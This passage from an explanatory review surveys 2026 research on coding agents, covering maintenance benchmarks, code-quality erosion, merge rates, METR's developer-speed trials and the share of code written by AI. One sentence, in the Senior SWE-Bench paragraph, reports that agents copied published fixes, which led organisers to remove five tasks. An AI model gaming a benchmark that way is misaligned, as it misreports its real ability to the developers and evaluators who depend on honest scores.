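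These counts combine all eight models, whose results differed greatly. GPT-5.5 failed 138 of 720 checks on simultaneous requests, time and invalid input, while GLM-5.2 failed 528. Mercor also stresses that the models did much worse on each product's central feature than on basics such as logging in. But for each product, its chart compares the group of tests on which the models did best with the group on which they did worst, so some gap was inevitable.

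The browser tests revealed a different fault, in which functions existed but users couldn't reach them on the screen. GPT-5.5's imitation of HubSpot, which keeps track of a company's customers, passed about 85% of the automated checks but only about 14% of the browser checks. A benchmark that only calls functions directly would have missed this fault.

### Who wrote the specifications

The specifications for E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo describe software that already existed. For E2E-SWE, an engineer and an LLM studied a finished project, wrote the tests and then wrote a specification to cover everything in them. The LLM did most of the drafting, while the engineer looked for gaps and made the design decisions. LLMs wrote the Zero2Repo specifications from the projects' code, and the authors spent an hour or two checking each task. Mercor's experts wrote a working solution to go with each specification.

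The agents therefore started with requirements that somebody had already shown to be possible and consistent. They did not have to find out what people want, a task that takes up much of James Bennett's working time. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this. They divide software development into two stages, writing a specification with an LLM's help and then implementing it, and they test only the second.

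They also filled gaps in many specifications after watching agents fail because of those gaps. In ordinary work, an agent would have to notice such gaps, then ask someone or make a good guess. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore evidence that an engineer need not direct the programming, but they don't show whether people must decide what to build.

Benchmark designers also write the tests that determine whether the work is finished. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) examines whether agents could write these tests themselves. It has specifications for 165 applications and versions of each application that break exactly one requirement. A good test suite should reject every broken version. The six agents in the study could implement specifications that they couldn't test adequately, which is a particular problem for unattended runs.

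A fixed specification also lets the agent choose a structure knowing every requirement, whereas users of real software ask for changes after they have tried it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a test closer to real development, in which the agent starts from an existing project and receives new requirements in stages. At each stage, the program must meet the new requirements and all the earlier ones.

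## Maintenance, code quality and developers' time

Maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost, according to older research cited in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents maintain software by having them change the same program many times.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turns stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent handles one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never receives the results.

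The ten models completed about 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code, but only 51% of the chains. A chain counted as completed if the program passed every hidden test after the twentieth request. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, completed 67% of the chains, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, released in May.

The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't prove that agents damage the code they work on, because occasional failures on separate requests would add up to an even larger drop. Twenty independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time. The agents completed a similar share of the chains, 39%, without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. They reached 51% because they sometimes repaired old mistakes later. The same calculation would apply to people who succeeded at 95% of requests, and Cuadron and Gupta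 didn't test people on the chains.

Models from early 2026 did much worse on similar tests. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided the histories of seven large projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes averaging 570 lines. The best models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to build on their own work. The models added features at a steady rate, but regressions built up faster than they could fix them.

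In SWE-CI, a pair of agents tries to bring an old version of a project up to a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, the other implements them, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than a quarter of the time, but two Claude Opus models did so more than half the time. Each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones.

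*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on 212 small changes to code written by people, but didn't test maintenance over time. Each model had one attempt at each change and couldn't run the code and correct it. Success rates ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the project.

### Whether earlier changes make later ones harder

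To test whether an agent's earlier work causes later failures, researchers have to give it the same task on two versions of the program. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 sequences of three changes. The agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own.

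In a project that reads files listing the differences between two versions of a text, an agent's first change split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent could do the next task when it started from the developers' code, but it failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers'. The gap was 14 points if all earlier tests also had to pass, but two thirds of the agents' versions already failed an earlier test before the new task began. On their own versions that passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

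Cuadron and Gupta found much the same with stronger models. When every earlier request had passed its tests, success on the next one was on average only one point lower on agents' code than on people's. It fell as undetected failures accumulated:

| Model | No earlier request failing | One failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
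| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some of this decline occurs because hard requests often follow other hard ones. But the agents' earlier mistakes also contributed, since the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' code instead of their own.

Agents rarely found these mistakes by themselves, and having agents review the code didn't help much. The models were right 53% of the time when asked whether finished code was correct. Some models accepted most of the wrong code, while others rejected about half of the correct code.

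After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct changes lowered the share by at most two points. The gain supports only a weak form of the human-in-charge claim, because a user who notices that the program is broken could send the same message without being an engineer.

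Both studies are weak evidence against Naur's prediction that a program's structure decays when nobody who understands the design is in control. They used fixed tests and mostly small Python projects (Pan and colleagues' median project has 1,744 lines), and three changes are too few for slow decay to show.

### Code that works but gets worse

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures that kind of decay. An agent writes a program from an empty folder and then extends it in stages without knowing what will come next. In one of the 36 problems, it builds a tool for searching Python code. Later stages add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

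Erosion, one of the two quality measures, shows how much of a program's complexity is in its most complicated functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it. Orlanski and colleagues multiply this number by the square root of the function's length in lines to get the function's "mass". Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above ten.

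Suppose a program consists of one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 40. Its mass is 400, and its erosion is 1, the maximum. If the programmer splits it into four functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 10, the mass falls to 200 and the erosion to 0. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

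For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the projects were mature while the agents' programs were new. Growth per stage also isn't equivalent to growth per commit, because each stage adds a whole feature, whereas a human commit may change only a few lines.

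Agents can write tidier code when asked. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. However, the share of stages at which its program passed all the tests up to that point also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the prompt, most models' code started out better but still got worse over time.

No model in the original study completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 14.8%, and by late November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had raised it only to 16.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. This measure is strict because an early mistake spoils every later stage unless the agent repairs it. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of stages. Its verbosity was 0.16, slightly below the human average in the original study, but its erosion was still 0.56.

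These results show that agents' code tends to become more complicated, but not that the complexity causes later failures. Pan and colleagues looked for such a link among programs that passed all earlier tests. None of the six properties they measured, including complexity and the size of the change, predicted when an agent's own code would make the agent fail. A longer test might find a link, and people may find complicated code harder to change than agents do.

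### Projects that adopted agents

Benchmarks don't measure the work teams do to review and repair agents' code, so researchers have also studied real projects before and after they began using agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that commits in four projects rose from 151 to 752 after they adopted the agent OpenHands. It cautions against attributing this fivefold rise to the agent, because a team may adopt an agent just as it begins a burst of work.

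A better method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in adopters with the change in similar projects that haven't adopted agents. If adopters go from 100 commits a month to 150 and the others go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of the agents is 30 of the 50 extra commits. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used this method on projects, most of which adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. It matched each one with projects in the same programming language that had a similar history of activity, and separated projects that already used an AI code editor from those with no sign of one. An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), used the same method on projects that adopted the editor Cursor.

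| Change after adoption | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Lines added | +77% | No clear change | +29% |
| Automatic warnings about code | +18% | +19%, but uncertain | +30% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% | +42% |
| Duplicated lines | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Cursor's adopters added significantly more code only in the first two months, but the number of warnings and the code's complexity stayed higher after that. The warnings come from programs that inspect code without running it, so they indicate only possible defects.

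Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher two months before they adopted their first agent, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Almost all of their data also predate Opus 4.5, so newer agents may have different effects.

There is less evidence on security. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites controlled studies that found no significant increase in vulnerabilities when developers used AI. It also cites research in which AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, and experienced core developers did most of that rework. An agent can therefore speed up one contributor while slowing down another.

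### What maintainers accept

Contributors usually propose a change as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In one study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers merged such pull requests less often than other pull requests by the same people in the same projects.

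Comparing agents with people across different projects can even reverse the result, so that agents have a higher merge rate overall despite having a lower one in each project. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of people's changes and 91% of agents', while a strict one merges 60% and 56%. If people send half their changes to each project but agents send 90% of theirs to the lenient one, the overall merge rate is 77.5% for people and 87.5% for agents.

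*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the files that configure servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests made with undisclosed agents, compared with 78.9% of people's. Within the same project, however, the merge rate was four points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and about ten points lower for declared agents. Agents' pull requests were also several times longer than people's, and maintainers tend to merge long ones less often.

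A low merge rate doesn't always mean poor code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from coding agents and people in five projects. Nearly all the agents' pull requests came from Cognition's Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Once someone else had approved a change, the rates were almost equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people.

Most of the gap comes from changes that nobody else approved. People got 61% of their unapproved changes merged, usually by merging them themselves, while agents got 12% merged. If agents had matched that 61%, their overall merge rate would have been about 73%. In one project, the same deletion was merged under a person's name but stalled under a bot's. The merge rate therefore partly measures trust and permission to merge.

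A merged change may also have had little human scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, 58% had only agents as recorded reviewers and 8% had only people. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so these figures could understate how much they check.

Some benchmarks now grade code changes more as a maintainer would. On Senior SWE-Bench in July 2026, GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of tasks, but only 15.9% also met the design standards, according to *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). Fable 5 produced fewer working solutions (46.5%) but more that also met the design standards (29.1%). Opus 5.5 has since achieved the best score, 39.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, although the organisers removed five tasks after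 agents copied published fixes.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that gives no credit for a code change with a fault that would make a maintainer block it. On its 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored best, at 13.4%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, chose the tasks to be difficult, so the score doesn't show how often maintainers would block ordinary changes.

### METR's trials of developer speed

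In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. If developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it was. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks similar in difficulty, apart from chance differences.

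*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier trial in which freelancers finished a small standard programming task 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

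The 19% figure describes tools that are long out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that models had improved so much since February 2025 that a slowdown had become much harder to believe. The participant also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

This problem became much worse in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. Their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers' tasks took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so the trial didn't establish that AI made either group faster.

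METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI doesn't help with seven of them but cuts the other three to one hour each. This reduces the total from 50 hours to 38, a saving of 24%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

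Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026 and that its own estimates of the speedup are probably too low. It planned to change the design, for example by running shorter, more intensive experiments, but doesn't seem to have published a later trial.

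The best recent evidence comes from a large study without random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers when the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It estimates that engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted all four months of the study.

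If the pull requests and working hours stayed the same, this would mean about 19% less time per pull request. But engineers who already merged more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so the estimate depends on how well the study corrected for such differences. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which makes one of the two tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a merged pull request isn't a measure of value.

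### Why speed and ability are different

None of these studies measures how complex a program an agent can build. An agent can do a whole job by itself and still take up more of an engineer's time than it saves. Suppose an engineer could fix a fault in a familiar program in an hour. An agent fixes it in 20 minutes, but the engineer spends 30 minutes describing the problem and 45 minutes checking the result, which is 15 minutes more than fixing it without the agent would have taken.

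Conversely, an agent can make an engineer faster without doing any of the difficult work. An engineer might spend three days designing a payment system while an agent saves them half a day by writing the documentation and some simple tests.

METR's time horizon compares models with skilled people who are new to the code, while its trials involved developers working on their own projects. An agent can beat a newcomer and still be slower than the person who wrote the program. A speedup or slowdown in such a trial is therefore poor evidence of whether LLMs can write more than trivial software.

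### The share of code written by AI

Companies and commentators often cite the share of code that AI writes as a sign of what it can do. The published figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. METR put Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub at about 4% in early 2026. The blog post *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026) gives a secondhand figure of 26.9% for AI-generated code in production. At the companies that make coding agents, the figure can reach 100% for particular people or products, as with Boris Cherny's month of work at Anthropic and the million-line product at OpenAI.

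Counts that rely on agents' signatures will miss a lot of code. In the study of infrastructure files, agent use was undisclosed in 72% of the agents' pull requests. Line counts can overstate agents' contribution, because needlessly long code raises their share.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by a model wouldn't measure how independently the model worked. If a developer dictates every function to a model and corrects each one, the program can be entirely AI-written even though the developer made all the decisions. Claude's replacement for Direct2D makes up only about a fifth of Paint.NET's code, but Claude wrote that part with far less direction.
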